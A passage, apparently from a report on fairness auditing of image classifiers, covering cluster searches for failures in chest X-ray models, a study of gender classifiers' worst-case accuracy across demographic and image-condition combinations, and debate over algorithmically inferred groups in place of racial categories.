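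An experiment with artificial marks gives better evidence that the search can find real failures. The researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, placing each mark on 80 per cent of the images with an enlarged heart and 20 per cent of the others, so a model trained on them could use the marks as a shortcut. Without any information about the marks, the search separated the images into the four combinations of marks and revealed the differences in accuracy between them. An audit with information about only one mark missed the largest gaps. However, the marks were deliberately strong, and a real cause of error might be much harder to isolate.

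The real clusters were linked more closely to how the X-ray was taken than to the patient's demographics. Frontal and side views rarely shared a cluster, and medical devices such as tubes distinguished several others. Some of these links make clinical sense. For example, the heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back than when it passes from back to front. Sex was only mildly associated with five clusters, and the Pacific Islander link was the only one involving ethnicity.

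One cluster was linked to patients who needed an interpreter, and the model's sensitivity there was 0.37, compared with 0.47 overall. This is closer to a difference by national origin than anything in the paper's audit by race, but the researchers could recognise it only because the hospital had recorded the need for an interpreter. They couldn't fully explain several other clusters with the recorded information.

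The groups also depend on the image model used in the search. When the researchers replaced the general image model with one trained on medical images, the gaps were similar but the clusters were different. Four of the 15 now had links to lung disease, and one consisted of older patients. Two hospitals could therefore run the same kind of search on the same diagnostic model and report results for different groups.

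### Crossing demographics with image conditions

An auditor with demographic labels can combine them with the conditions in which a system operates. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) did this for two models that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. They divided three public photo datasets by characteristics such as race and age, then by conditions such as lighting, blur and eyeglasses, and then by combinations of both. The table compares each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy for the worst combination.

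| Photographs | Model | Overall | Worst combination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 71.7% | 21.0 points |
| FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 71.4% | 21.6 points |
| UTKFace | ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 93.7% | 74.2% | 19.5 points |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 91.4% | 7.5 points |
| CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 98.7% | 90.6% | 8.2 points |

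Image conditions alone explain part of these gaps. ResNet-50's accuracy on low-quality FairFace images was 83.4 per cent, 9 points below its overall accuracy. The paper doesn't give the accuracy for the worst demographic group across all image conditions, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from demographics alone and how much from the combination of demographics and image conditions.

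The worst groups also appear to be small, since an accuracy of 65.91 per cent would fit 29 correct answers out of 44. Among 100 groups of that size, the worst would typically score about 10 points below average by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points.

Aslam and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the models and repeated the audit with the same groups. One method cut the 26.4-point gap to 16.7 points. About 7 points of that reduction came from higher accuracy in the worst group, and the other 3 came from lower overall accuracy. No method worked best for every model and dataset.

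### Finding a failure without knowing whom it affects

In 2018, Benthall and Haynes proposed something close to replacing racial categories altogether with groups found by an algorithm. They argue that a system that ignores race can reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial categories helps to entrench those categories. Their solution is for an algorithm to infer "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation in housing and social networks, and for designers to use those groups when they correct a model for unfairness.

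Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis but call replacing race in this way "a grave error". People still treat one another according to race, whatever groups an algorithm produces. Groups based on where people live may also be a poor guide to discrimination in hiring or policing, and people are likely to interpret them as races anyway.

The X-ray clusters have a more basic limitation as a substitute for granular labels, which is that they don't show whether error rates differ between demographic groups. For example, a search might find a cluster of blurred images in which a model is wrong 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. If 30 per cent of Korean patients' images fall in this cluster but only 10 per cent of other patients' images do, the blur gives Korean patients an error rate of 14.2 per cent and everyone else 11.4 per cent. If the shares are equal,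 the blur creates no gap. The search gives the same result in both cases. It could also miss a gap if the model does worse for Korean patients but their images are spread evenly across the clusters.

A hospital could use the search, like a surname list, to decide which patients to survey. It could survey samples of patients from inside and outside the failing cluster and compare the percentage of Korean patients in each.

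Some fixes don't require demographic labels. If blur causes the errors, sharper images would help everyone in the cluster, whatever their background. But if a patient alleged that the model served Korean people worse, the hospital couldn't check this without knowing which of its patients were Korean.
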